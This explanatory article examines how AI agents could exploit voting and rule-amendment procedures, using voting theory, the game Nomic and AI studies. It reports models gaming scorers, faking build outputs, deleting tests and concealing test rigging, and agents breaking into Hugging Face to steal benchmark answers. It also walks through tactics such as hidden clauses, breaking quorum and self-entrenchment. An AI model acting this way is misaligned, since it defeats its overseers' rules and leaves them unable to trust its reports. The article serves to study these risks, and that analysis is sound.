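# How AI agents game the rule-making procedures that govern them

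## What it means for an agent to game a rule-making procedure

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools and memory, that takes actions over many steps. Some agents help make the rules that bind them by proposing rules, voting on them or editing them directly. An agent games such a procedure when it uses the procedure's own steps (who may vote, how many must turn up, what the ballot shows) to get a result that the designers meant it to prevent. The subject draws on voting theory, computer security and research on how AI systems exploit badly stated goals. Direct measurements are scarce. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks test whether agents reach their objectives, but not whether they keep to their roles and follow procedure along the way.

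Suppose five agents fish the same lake. Each may take at most ten fish a day, and a majority of votes cast can change any rule if at least three agents vote. The catch limit is an operating rule, which governs ordinary conduct. The voting rule is an amendment rule, which sets out how any rule, including itself, may change.

Agent A is allowed ten fish a day from a lake and is trying to get more. It can take fourteen and report ten, which breaks the rule. It can take ten from the lake and four more from the stream that feeds it, which exploits a loophole, since the wording of the limit allows this, though it defeats the limit's purpose. Or it can exploit the procedure that makes the rules, by proposing a bill on net repairs with a last clause that raises A's own limit to twenty, and calling the vote while two of the other agents are offline. The bill passes 2 to 1, and from then on A takes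 twenty fish a day without breaking any rule.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran an experiment with a similar setting. Groups of five language-model agents shared a simulated fishery, wrote laws for it as short Python programs, voted on them and bore the consequences.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier made a similar distinction for human institutions in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He defines a hack as something that follows a system's rules but subverts their intent, so it is not cheating. Companies that shift profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries hack the tax code. A lobbyist who slips an exemption into a tax bill, sometimes without the sponsoring legislator noticing, hacks the legislative process that produces the code.

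Language models can find loopholes. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one. When asked separately what the user wanted, the same model correctly answered every time that the user wanted more than one. The researchers supplied the selfish goal, so the result is evidence of what models can do with an ambiguous instruction, but much weaker evidence of what they do unprompted.

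### Between gaming a score and tampering with it

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a stated goal or rule while defeating its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was given a batch of tasks that included summarising an article, but the article's file was empty. The model read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Every frontier model in the study gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Explicitly telling the models not to do this reduced the behaviour substantially but did not eliminate it.

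Reward tampering means changing the process that computes an agent's score instead of doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) limits the term to improper influence on the reward process itself and expressly excludes gaming. Its running example is a grid where an agent gains a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. An agent that edited the scoring program so that rocks earned points too would be tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also distinguishes exploiting a flaw in the reward function from interfering with the process that computes the reward.

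The line between specification gaming and tampering is blurry in practice. *SysAdmin* (2026) classifies several incidents as specification gaming. GPT-5 Mini could not compile the database program SQLite, so it built a fake executable that mimicked the output the tests checked for, without changing the tests. GPT-5.2 also failed to compile SQLite and wrote its own test file. In another run, it deleted the test script after fifteen turns of trouble with a git server. Both of GPT-5.2's actions look more like tampering under the definition of Everitt and colleagues.

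Gaming a rule-making procedure resembles both specification gaming and tampering. Agent A followed every step of the amendment rule as written, just as a specification gamer stays within the letter of its task. But a specification gamer leaves the specification unchanged, whereas A changed the standard that its later conduct has to meet, as a tamperer does, and the lake's new law also binds the other four agents. A made this change through the authorised route, which a tamperer would go around, with another agent's vote and two agents absent. An auditor who compares A's catch with the rules in force will find nothing wrong, and would have to look at how the rule was passed to find the problem.

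### From the franchise to the ballot

An agent can game a rule-making procedure at eight steps: the franchise (who can vote), the proposal, the agenda, the information voters see, the quorum, the count, execution and later amendment.

The franchise is the set of agents that may vote. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated town of ten agents, a proposal that wins a 70% supermajority can create a new agent or remove an existing one, so the agents can vote to change the franchise. A bloc can exploit this by first changing who can vote and then changing the rule. Where outsiders may join, one owner can register many agents. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for agent economies on a blockchain, counters this by requiring a deposit from every agent that registers.

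An agent can game the proposal step by submitting so much text that the others approve bills without reading them, including one with a hidden clause. To keep out nuisance bills, Ruan and Zhang require each proposal to have at least five sponsors, but this also prevents a minority of four from proposing anything.

Agenda control is power over which proposals come to a vote, in what order and in what bundles. Agent A used a bundle when it tied its private quota to net repairs that others wanted. Voting theory shows that order alone can sometimes decide the winner. Screening proposals is also a form of agenda control. In *Emergence World*, an administrator model reviews each proposal for clarity and duplication before the vote, and an agent that could get a rival's bill marked as a duplicate could stop it without having to vote it down.

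An agent can also game a vote through the voters' sources of information. Rehm took one law from the log of a simulated fishery and replayed the vote with small edits. When the ballot's preview named the agent that the law would remove immediately, 8% of ballots approved it. When the removal was deferred to a later round, so that the preview showed no effects, 55% did. Concealment explains only part of the gap. Voters who saw the full source code still approved the deferred removal 35% of the time and the immediate one 4% of the time, and most voters in the deferred condition mentioned the removal when they gave their reasons. A proposer may therefore be able to win votes for a harsh clause by postponing it, even if voters can see it.

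An agent can also influence the voters. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model in which stakeholders vote on the resources an agent gets, treats it as an open problem that the agent can win resources by persuading the stakeholders, faking grass-roots support or behaving well for show.

### The quorum

A quorum is the minimum participation for a vote to count. Suppose a body of ten members has a quorum of six. Five members favour a motion, two oppose it, and three take no interest and stay away. If the two opponents vote, seven members have taken part and the motion passes 5 to 2. If both opponents stay away, only five members have voted, so the body misses its quorum and the motion fails.

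The two opponents have to coordinate. If only one stays away, six members vote and the motion passes 5 to 1, which it could not have done without the no vote. Two agents with a shared message channel could agree to stay away in a single exchange.

The problem is well known from human referendums. In the *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against quorums in principle. It gives the example of a proposal that 48% of electors support and 5% oppose, while 47% intend to abstain. Under a 50% turnout quorum, the 5% can block the proposal by staying at home. *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (2008) tested for this effect in referendums held in European Union countries between 1970 and 2007, and found that a participation quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points.

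The fix is to require a minimum number of votes in favour instead of a minimum turnout. *Referendums in Europe* calls the first a quorum of approval, which is set as a share of the whole electorate, and the second a quorum of participation. If the ten-member body required five votes in favour instead of six votes of any kind, the motion would pass whether or not its opponents turned up. Theorists call the perverse reward for staying away the no-show paradox. *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness* identifies referendum procedures that avoid it and still have a quorum, though not a quorum of participation.

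### Seventy per cent of what

Ratification is the vote that turns a proposal into a rule in force. The proposal passes if the share of yes votes reaches a threshold, but a threshold of 70% is ambiguous until someone states what it is a share of. Suppose eight members are present, and five vote yes, one votes no and two abstain. The proposal passes if abstentions are left out of the count, because five of six is 83%, but fails if all members present are counted, because five of eight is 62.5%.

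| 70% as a share of | Base | Yes votes needed | Result with 5 yes, 1 no |
|---|---|---|---|
| all members | 10 | 7 | fails, at 50% |
| members present | 8 | 6 | fails, at 62.5% |
| votes cast | 6 | 5 | passes, at 83% |

Supporters of a proposal can game each base in a different way. When the base is members present, an abstention has the same effect as a no, and the supporters can win by getting the two undecided members to leave the room, which gives them five votes out of six. When the base is all members, absences don't help, but removing members from the list does. If a simple majority can remove inactive members, the five supporters can remove three and then hold five votes out of seven, or 71%.

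Real electoral law mixes these bases. The Moldovan draft examined in the *Joint Opinion on the Draft Electoral Code* requires approval by half of all registered voters on questions of sovereignty. Dismissing a mayor requires at least as many votes as elected the mayor, and at least half of the ballots cast. Constitutional, legislative and local referendums also need a turnout of one third.

### After the vote

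An executor, which may be a program, a model or a person, carries out the passed rule. In *Emergence World* the administrator model does this, including when a rule changes the constitution or the simulation's parameters. A proposer can exploit such an executor with wording that voters read narrowly and the model applies broadly. Ruan and Zhang try to prevent mismatches between the approved rule and the executed one by automatically checking that each parameter of the deployed contract equals the one the agents approved. In Rehm's fishery the law is written as code from the start, so it doesn't need to be translated after the vote. But the code runs again every round, so a clause that did nothing at the time of the vote can take effect much later.

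Gaming the later amendment of rules has the longest-lasting effects. Suppose that changing the rules takes seven votes of ten. A bloc that has seven votes for one day can use them to lower the threshold to five, and so stay in power after two of its members leave. It can also require nine votes to repeal what it has just passed. Making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules is called entrenchment. Ruan and Zhang let only humans change the procedural rules and the quorum floors.

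Capture means that some members of a rule-making body, or an outsider, control it for their own ends. A single exploit isn't necessarily capture, since a bloc that wins once by breaking a quorum can lose the next vote. But a bloc that has changed who can vote, or how rules are amended, in its own favour may not need further exploits to stay in control.

### Weakness, attempt, completed exploit

Evidence that agents game these procedures comes in three grades, from weakest to strongest: a weakness that someone could exploit, an agent's attempt to exploit one, and an agent's success. Arithmetic can be enough to show a weakness, as with the quorum of six. A mistake that nobody can exploit does not count as a weakness. For example, the Belfer Center essay mentions a typo in the 2017 US tax law that gave bereaved military families unexpected tax bills, but no taxpayer could use it to pay less.

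Rehm's replayed vote is evidence of a weakness. An agent wrote the original law, including its dormant removal clause, and the group passed it. But Rehm made the edits that caused the jump from 8% to 55%, and the study does not establish that the agent had delayed the removal to get it past the voters.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between propensity, the tendency to attempt an act, and capability, the ability to perform it. An unprompted attempt is evidence of propensity whether or not it succeeds, but even a complete exploit is evidence of little more than capability if the experimenter's prompt asked for it. The paper compares research on AI scheming with the ape-language projects of the 1970s, which relied on striking anecdotes until Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers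 had been cueing the signs.

The word "tried" implies a purpose, and purpose is hard to infer from behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is difficult at best to attribute beliefs and goals to current language models, and that there may be no determinate answer about which ones they have. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have a theory about its owner's beliefs, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Models also readily play roles, so an agent cast as a politician in a simulated parliament may be acting out a familiar character when it plots.

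A model's own explanation is not enough to establish why it acted. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson gave models a maths test along with a note in which a "previous instance" of the model admitted to having rigged the test to prevent a military use. DeepSeek R1 concealed the rigging in 47% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, the rate fell to 7%, which suggests that R1 was acting mainly to stay consistent with its supposed earlier self, more than out of ethical concern about weapons. In another experiment, removing the reasons a model cited most often did not change its behaviour the most. They found that changing one feature of the situation and running it again was by far the best test of a motive.

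The same test would work on a broken quorum. If an agent misses a vote and the motion fails for lack of a quorum, the agent may have stayed away to block the motion, or it may have lost track of the schedule. To help tell which, a researcher could remove the quorum requirement and rerun the vote. If the agent now turns up to vote no, it was probably responding to the quorum.

Such reruns are seldom available outside the laboratory, and motives can remain unclear even after serious incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported that they did so to steal solutions to a benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. According to the same article, the evaluation organisation METR still called on AI companies to investigate what motives lay behind the most serious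 incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers conducting the investigations.

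## What voting theory says about rules that can change themselves

Voting theory can reveal a weakness in a procedure before any agent tries to exploit it. Two of its results apply directly to agents that vote on their own rules. One is about when a voter gains by misreporting its preferences, and the other is about which voting rules survive when members can vote to replace them.

### When a dishonest ballot pays

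Suppose three agents must choose one of three catch limits, A, B or C. Each votes for one limit, the limit with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Agent 1 votes for A and agent 2 for B. Agent 3 likes C best, then B, then A. If it votes honestly for C, A wins the three-way tie, but if it votes for B, B wins 2 to 1. The example is adapted from Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*.

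A different tie-break would fix this case but create others. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner without using chance, accepts any ranking of the options from any voter, and lets at least three options win under some set of ballots. Under any such rule, for some combination of preferences, a voter can get a better result by misreporting its own, unless the rule has a dictator, a fixed voter whose favourite always wins. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite published a proof two years later.

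Each condition suggests a way out. If the options lie on a line, and every voter likes an option less the further it is from the voter's favourite, the body can adopt the middle request. If five agents want limits of 6, 8, 10, 14 and 20 fish, the limit is 10. The agent that wants 14 gains nothing by asking for 50, because the middle stays at 10, and asking for less than 10 would only lower the limit. But designers can't make agents have preferences like these. Adding chance offers limited help, because Gibbard later proved that a random rule that gives voters no reason to lie must be a lottery over rules, each of which either counts only one voter's ballot or allows only two options to win.

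Another defence is to make the dishonest ballot hard to find. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. That gives little protection in a small body voting on, say, five options, because a program can try all 120 possible rankings. Conitzer and Walsh also warn that well-informed voters may cast more effective votes than the rest, which could happen in a body that mixes strong and weak models.

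### Why a single yes-or-no vote escapes

A vote on one motion has only two outcomes, so the theorem does not apply. Under a simple majority or supermajority rule, a member who wants the motion to pass can only hurt its chances by voting no. More generally, *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) states that a yes-or-no rule gives nobody a reason to lie if an extra yes vote can never defeat a motion and a unanimous vote always prevails.

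An agent that wants to game such a body therefore has to target the procedures around the vote. It can use a turnout quorum, which adds the option of staying away. It can also use the agenda, the bundling of clauses, or the rules on who may vote. Those last three work because a body seldom takes just one yes-or-no vote. Two votes in a row can choose among three outcomes, and then the theorem applies again.

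### Choosing the winner by ordering the votes

Suppose three voters rank options A, B and C as follows:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In the Condorcet paradox, majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) illustrates this with three voters. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1.

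Now let the chair put two options to a vote and then set the winner against the third.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

The option that the chair holds back always wins, so the chair can pick any of the three without voting or misleading anyone.

This assumes that the voters don't look ahead. If A meets B first, voter 1 can foresee that A would then lose to C, its last choice. It does better to vote for B, which then beats A and goes on to beat C. Voter 1 gains by misreporting its preference, as the theorem leads us to expect. The chair still has power, though. If it wants C and expects the voters to look ahead, it can open with B against C. Voter 2 can see that B would lose to A in the second round, so it switches to C, and C wins. To control the result, the chair has to know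 how its voters reason, which may be easy if they are copies of a model it can query.

Of the 216 ways three voters can rank three options, only 12 produce a cycle. No cycle arises when preferences are orderly in the way the catch-limit example required. A body can also avoid voting in sequence by collecting full rankings, as Ruan and Zhang do with a method that elects any option that beats every other head to head. When the preferences form a cycle, no such option exists, and the method needs another rule to pick a winner.

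### Bundles and the list of voters

Bundling can pass clauses that would all fail separately. Suppose that, of five voters, voters 4 and 5 favour the first of three clauses, voters 3 and 5 the second, and voters 3 and 4 the third. Each clause would fail 3 to 2 in a separate vote. But voters 3, 4 and 5 each favour two of the three clauses, so if they care about the clauses equally, the package passes 3 to 2. This example applies one of Miller's tables. Everyone has read the bill and voted honestly, so a longer reading period would not help.

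Separate votes on each clause would prevent this, but some clauses are worth little unless they pass together. Bundling can also create a cycle where none existed. In another of Miller's examples, three voters consider two yes-or-no issues. The four possible combinations form a complete cycle because two of the voters each care most about the issue on which they are in the minority. An agent that can write packages and schedule votes on them may therefore be able to create a cycle, instead of waiting for a disagreement that produces one.

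A bloc can gain more directly by changing who can vote. Suppose nine agents share 90 fish equally and a simple majority can expel members. Five agents expel the other four, which raises each remaining agent's share from 10 fish to 18. Three of the five then expel the other two and get 30 each. Two of those three expel the third and get 45 each. The expulsions stop there because neither remaining agent can outvote the other.

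Three of the original five helped start a process that ended with their own expulsion. An agent that foresaw this might have voted against the first expulsion. Gafni examines a version of this reasoning for voters who choose between voting rules. Letting the voters look further ahead made more rules stable. In computations with four and five voters, some of the newly stable rules were also better for the voters than the rules that were stable without foresight.

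### Voting rules that survive a vote on themselves

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) asked which voting rules would last in a body that uses its current rule to decide whether to replace it. In their model, *n* voters choose between the status quo and a change. A voting rule is a number *s*, and the change passes if at least *s* voters support it. The voters pick the rule before they know what the change will be. Voter *i* knows only the probability *pᵢ* of favouring the change, and values a rule by *Uᵢ(s)*, the probability that the outcome under that rule will match the voter's wishes.

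A rule *s* is self-stable if, for every other rule *s′*, fewer than *s* voters prefer *s′*:

#{*i* : *Uᵢ(s′)* > *Uᵢ(s)*} < *s*

In words, any motion to replace the rule would fail under the rule itself.

The uncertainty about future votes is essential because once members know whether they support a particular bill, a group large enough to lower the threshold is already large enough to pass the bill.

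In Barberà and Jackson's numerical example, six of ten voters are eager for change and favour it with probability 0.99, while four are cautious and favour it with probability 0.01. An eager voter can find its preferred threshold by asking how likely it is to be among the supporters when a given number of voters want a change. If exactly three do, all three are almost certainly eager, so its chance of being one of them is just under one half, and it would rather the change failed. If exactly four do, its chance is about two thirds, so it prefers a threshold of 4. By the same reasoning, a cautious voter prefers a threshold of 8.

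| Votes required | Members who want a change of rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 cautious, to raise it | they succeed |
| 5 | 6 eager, to lower it; 4 cautious, to raise it | the eager succeed |
| 6 (simple majority) | 6 eager, to lower it; 4 cautious, to raise it | the eager succeed |
| 7 | 6 eager, to lower it; 4 cautious, to raise it | both fail |
| 8 | 6 eager, to lower it | they fail |

Everyone would raise a threshold below 4 or lower one above 8. Of the remaining thresholds, only 7 and 8 are self-stable. Simple majority, a threshold of 6, is not, and the eager voters can come to regret abandoning it. If they use their six votes to lower the threshold to 4, the four cautious voters can then raise it to 8, and six votes are too few to lower it again. The voters in the model compare only the current rule with its proposed replacement, so the eager ones don't foresee this.

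Some bodies have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters whose favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Under a threshold of 3, the first three voters lower it to 2. Under a threshold of 2, the last two have enough votes to raise it back to 3.

This is their reason for a separate and higher threshold for changing the rules. They define a constitution as a pair (*s*, *S*), in which *s* votes pass ordinary business and *S* votes change *s*. If the ten voters keep simple majority for ordinary business but require seven votes to change it, neither the six nor the four can change it. Simple majority is worth protecting in this model because it most often gives the voters, taken together, the outcome they want. Combined with unanimity for amendments, it is self-stable in every society the model covers. A lower amendment threshold makes the voting rule easier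 to change, but it can fail to protect simple majority when opinion is lopsided. In a body of sixteen with eleven eager voters, a two-thirds requirement does not protect simple majority, because eleven votes meet it.

California had a voting rule that took fewer votes to change than to satisfy. Until 2000, school bond measures there needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% and passed with 53.4%, which would not have met the new threshold.

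Gafni doubts that a second threshold gives much protection. Ordinary votes decide budgets, appointments and emergencies, and a majority that controls these can make the higher rule ineffective without amending it. An agent body has this problem if it needs nine votes to change its constitution but only six to replace the administrator that interprets it.

Gafni also drops the assumption that every member has an equal vote, and gets a bleaker result. If each voter is independently as likely to want a change as not, a dictatorship is the only rule that meets the earlier condition for honest voting and is sure to survive. The proof assumes that indifferent voters may back a replacement. If they always vote to keep the existing rule, some other rules also survive, such as majority rule among three members of a larger body. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about long-term drift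 than as a prediction about the next vote.

### Six votes to pass, nine to repeal

A majority can also raise the amendment threshold to protect rules that favor it. Suppose a body of ten decides everything by simple majority, so six votes are enough. Six members vote to raise their own catch limits. They then pass a second rule, again by 6 to 4, that requires nine votes to change any rule, including this one.

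If a body of *n* members requires *T* votes to make a change, then *n* − *T* + 1 members can block it. Before the second rule, it took five members to block a change, and now it takes two. If four of the six regret what they did and join the four who opposed it, repeal gets eight votes out of ten and still fails. The other two members keep their higher limits, even though the rule that lets them block repeal never had more than six supporters.

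The scheme needs the phrase "including this one" because without it, six members could repeal the nine-vote rule by simple majority and then restore the old limits. The philosopher Peter Suber used the game Nomic to explore whether a rule can coherently govern its own amendment.

Entrenchment lasts only while at least two members want it. In Barberà and Jackson's society of six eager and four cautious voters, all ten prefer a threshold of 8 to one of 9, so they would unanimously vote out the nine-vote rule. Unlike those voters, the six who raised their limits have past gains to protect. An agent planning to entrench itself would therefore do well to pass the benefit before the rule that protects it.

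One safeguard is to require any motion that raises a voting threshold to pass by the new threshold. The six would then have needed nine votes to impose a nine-vote rule. A standing threshold of seven votes for amendments would also have stopped them, but it would let any four members block a reform.

### From theorems to language models

These results establish that voting rules have weaknesses, but not that a language model will notice one, try to use it or succeed. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark to measure this, made up of 600 small elections under five voting rules. The model receives its own preferences and the other four ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would get it a better outcome than voting honestly. Such a ballot exists in exactly half of the elections.

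The scoring counts a dishonest ballot as a completed exploit if it gains something, and as at most an attempt if it doesn't. Even successes need careful interpretation, because a randomly chosen ballot is profitable 22% of the time when a profitable ballot exists, and two of the four prompts tell the model to get the best winner it can. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published these baselines without any language-model results, and found no peer-reviewed study that had measured the same thing.

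The closest evidence comes from matching, where agents rank possible partners and a mechanism pairs them off. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents knew everyone's preferences and how many places were available. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills first choices first, an agent can do worse by ranking honestly. Agents that misreported their preferences under it got partners they liked better than the ones they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under a second mechanism, few gained this way. These agents successfully exploited the rules, but they had information that voters seldom have.

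Many theories of voting treat voters as independent, which is a larger gap between the theory and agent bodies. Copies of one AI model may share both preferences and errors, and even different models often err together. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models judge how real-world questions had turned out. At the models' accuracy of about 82%, three independent judges should reach roughly 91% by majority vote, but the models' errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, and the actual gain was smaller. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

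Adding more voters does not solve this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among *N* agents as *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*, where *p* is each agent's accuracy and *ρ* is the average correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, ten agents reduce the variance only as much as about one and a half independent agents would, and no number of agents reduces it as much as two independent ones. Li and Hai (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, and showed that shared errors can also change which approval threshold works best. When they fitted their model to votes by 28 language models, it predicted committees' losses on new items better than a model that assumed independence.

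All of these studies used questions with right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about votes on rules, where agents may want different things. But they bear on how much a high threshold protects against a misleading bill. Suppose each of ten agents has a 30% chance of missing a hidden clause. If the agents err independently, at least six miss it 4.7% of the time, and at least nine miss it about once in 7,000 votes. If the agents are copies that always err together, both probabilities are 30%, so raising the threshold from six votes to nine adds no protection.

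The theory of self-stable rules also assumes that voters decide independently. Barberà and Jackson prove that, under this assumption, simple majority is self-stable when all voters are equally likely to favour change. Identical agents are equally likely to favour change, but their votes may not be independent. If ten copies of an agent always vote alike, every threshold from one to ten votes gives the same result, so no copy has a reason to prefer one threshold to another. In practice, copies with different prompts and memories may vote differently.

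Perfect agreement would also rule out voting cycles, so an agenda-setter would have no disagreements to exploit. A mixed body is more vulnerable. If six of its ten agents are copies that vote alike, they win every simple-majority vote, and whoever can sway that model has the power of a dictator, even though each agent has one vote.

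## Nomic, a game in which players change the rules

Peter Suber invented Nomic in 1982 as a small working model of a legal system that can amend itself. Players take turns proposing rule changes and vote on them. They can change any rule, including the rules about voting. Players have a motive to look for the weaknesses that voting theory predicts, because whoever controls the rules can win. Researchers have since had language models play Nomic and simpler games based on it.

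Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* prints the rules in an appendix titled *Nomic*. The game starts with 29 rules, of which Suber calls sixteen "immutable" and thirteen "mutable", but players can change both kinds. They can change a mutable rule by an ordinary vote. To change an immutable rule, they must first make it mutable, a step called transmutation, which needs a unanimous vote. If a mutable rule conflicts with an immutable one, the immutable rule prevails and the mutable one is void. Without that priority, a simple majority could override immutable rules by passing mutable ones that contradict them.

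On each turn a player proposes one rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player throws a die and adds the result to its score. At first a proposal needs a unanimous vote. Once everyone has had two turns, the threshold drops automatically to a simple majority, unless the players have already amended that rule. All players must vote on every proposal, so nobody can break a quorum by staying away.

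The first player to reach 100 points wins. Reaching 100 by die rolls alone would take about 29 turns, but votes also affect the score. A player whose proposal fails loses 10 points. When a proposal passes, everyone who voted against it gains 10.

If players disagree about whether a move is legal, the player who took the previous turn becomes the Judge. The Judge's ruling stands unless all the other players vote to overrule it before the next turn. Earlier rulings do not bind later Judges. If the rules do not cover a question or are unclear, the Judge first considers the custom and spirit of the game.

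The 100-point target is in a mutable rule, so once the voting threshold has dropped, a simple majority can lower the target to 40 or award points for something new. An immutable rule requires that winning depend on points. If the players make that rule mutable, a simple majority can then define winning however it likes. A player who votes for this transmutation therefore gives up its veto over how winning is redefined. One member of a bloc could propose the transmutation and give a harmless reason, and another could propose a very different amendment on the following turn.

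### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

Suppose a body of ten requires seven votes to change its rules, and seven members vote to lower the requirement to five. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross treated a new rule's validity as a conclusion drawn from the rule that authorised it. Suber calls this the inference model. It makes the vote paradoxical, because the new five-vote rule contradicts the seven-vote rule that is supposed to make it valid.

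Real legal systems amend their amendment rules anyway. Suber's answer relies on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a system's most basic rules rest on acceptance by the people who operate it. On this view, the lower threshold is valid if the members then treat it as valid, even if the new rule can't be deduced from the old one. Suber grants that the inference model might suit games better than law, since a game's rules are nearly all explicit. But people choose whether to play a game, which suggests that its rules get their authority from the players' agreement.

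The rules of Nomic expressly allow players to repeal the rule that authorizes the repeal. They also state that changing the rules must never become completely impermissible, but players can transmute that rule from immutable to mutable and then repeal it. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that the rule requiring players to obey the rules should be impossible to amend. Suber replied that players who repeal it "deserve what they get", and that he had included the rule so that players could amend it.

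As a last defence, human players can refuse to go along with a change that was technically valid. This defence is weaker when software carries out the rules, as in Rehm's fishery, whose laws run as code. A program will apply a lowered threshold whether or not the members regard it as legitimate.

### Weaknesses in the starting rules

Nomic's scoring gives players a reason to vote against proposals they like. Suppose five players have all finished their second turns, so three votes pass a proposal, and all five want the current one to pass. A player who expects three of the others to vote yes can expect to gain 10 points by voting no, which is more than any throw of the die. Even the proposer can do this. If three players do it at once, the proposal fails and the proposer loses 10 points.

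A player always gets some advantage from voting against a rival's proposal. If the proposal passes, the voter gains 10 points, and if it fails, the rival loses 10. A yes vote earns nothing directly. A player that cares only about its score therefore has reason to block a proposal unless the proposal's content is worth more to it than the advantage of voting no.

The tiers also do not protect the voting rules. Barberà and Jackson found that simple majority is stable when changing it requires unanimity. Nomic uses both thresholds, but the rule that sets simple majority is mutable, so a simple majority can replace it. The rule that gives each player one vote is mutable too. An immutable rule protects each player's right to vote, so three of five players cannot take that right from the other two, but they can give themselves three votes each. If one of the three later changes sides, the remaining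 two still win by 6 votes to 5.

Suber meant the two tiers to protect old rules from "a brief wave of fanaticism", but a brief majority can also use them to entrench new rules. Only changing a rule from immutable to mutable requires unanimity, while making a rule immutable is an ordinary change that a majority can pass. For example, three of five players can pass a rule that gives each of them 20 points a turn, then make it immutable on a later turn, both times by 3 to 2. Repealing the rule then requires a unanimous vote to make it mutable again, so each of the three has a veto. The other two players get 10 points for each vote they lost, or 20 points each, but the three make up that difference in a single turn.

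The procedure for settling disputes has a similar weakness. The other players can overrule a Judge only if they all agree, and they include the player whose move is in dispute. A player with a friendly Judge therefore cannot lose the dispute. The rules stop team-mates from judging each other's turns, but they do not stop informal allies from doing so.

Suber deliberately included another way to win. If further play becomes impossible, or the Judge finds a move equally legal and illegal, the first player who cannot complete a turn wins. Suber notes that a wily player could write a paradoxical rule that looks innocent, get the others to pass it and win. Timing matters because a rule takes effect as soon as the vote ends, before the proposer throws the die. A paradox about throwing the die would make the proposer the winner, but a paradox about making proposals would make the next player the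 winner. This is not quite gaming the procedure, since the designer allowed it. In a body that governed something other than a game, the same trick would exploit voters' incomplete understanding of a bill.

### What human players found

Human players have exploited loopholes in Nomic, at least by their own account. *Categorical Methods at the Crossroads* (2014), a report on a computer-science seminar, records a participant named Jeffrey recalling that policies in the game mostly came under attack from people who successfully found loopholes. His recollection does not include the rules involved or the steps the players took.

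Players of Agora, an online Nomic that has run since the 1990s, have written short theses analysing its procedure. One, by Vanyel, considers two kinds of error. If the officer who announces the result of a vote gets it wrong, Vanyel argues that the game should continue as if the officer had published the correct result. Players might also discover that someone they believed had left the game months ago was, on a technicality, still a member. That would change the quorum for every vote since, and so might change which rules had passed. Vanyel argues that the players should let the mistaken record stand in this case, because recalculating months of votes would be nearly impossible.

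Players can game both remedies. If the true facts always prevail, a player who notices a flaw in the membership list, which affects who can vote and whether there is a quorum, can keep quiet about it and reveal it only after losing an important vote. If the published record prevails, an officer can misreport a close vote and hope that nobody notices until too much depends on the result. Vanyel's thesis describes errors rather than scams, so it is evidence of a weakness but not of deliberate exploitation. Vanyel found it difficult to add both remedies to a game already in progress, and drafted a new set of starting rules instead.

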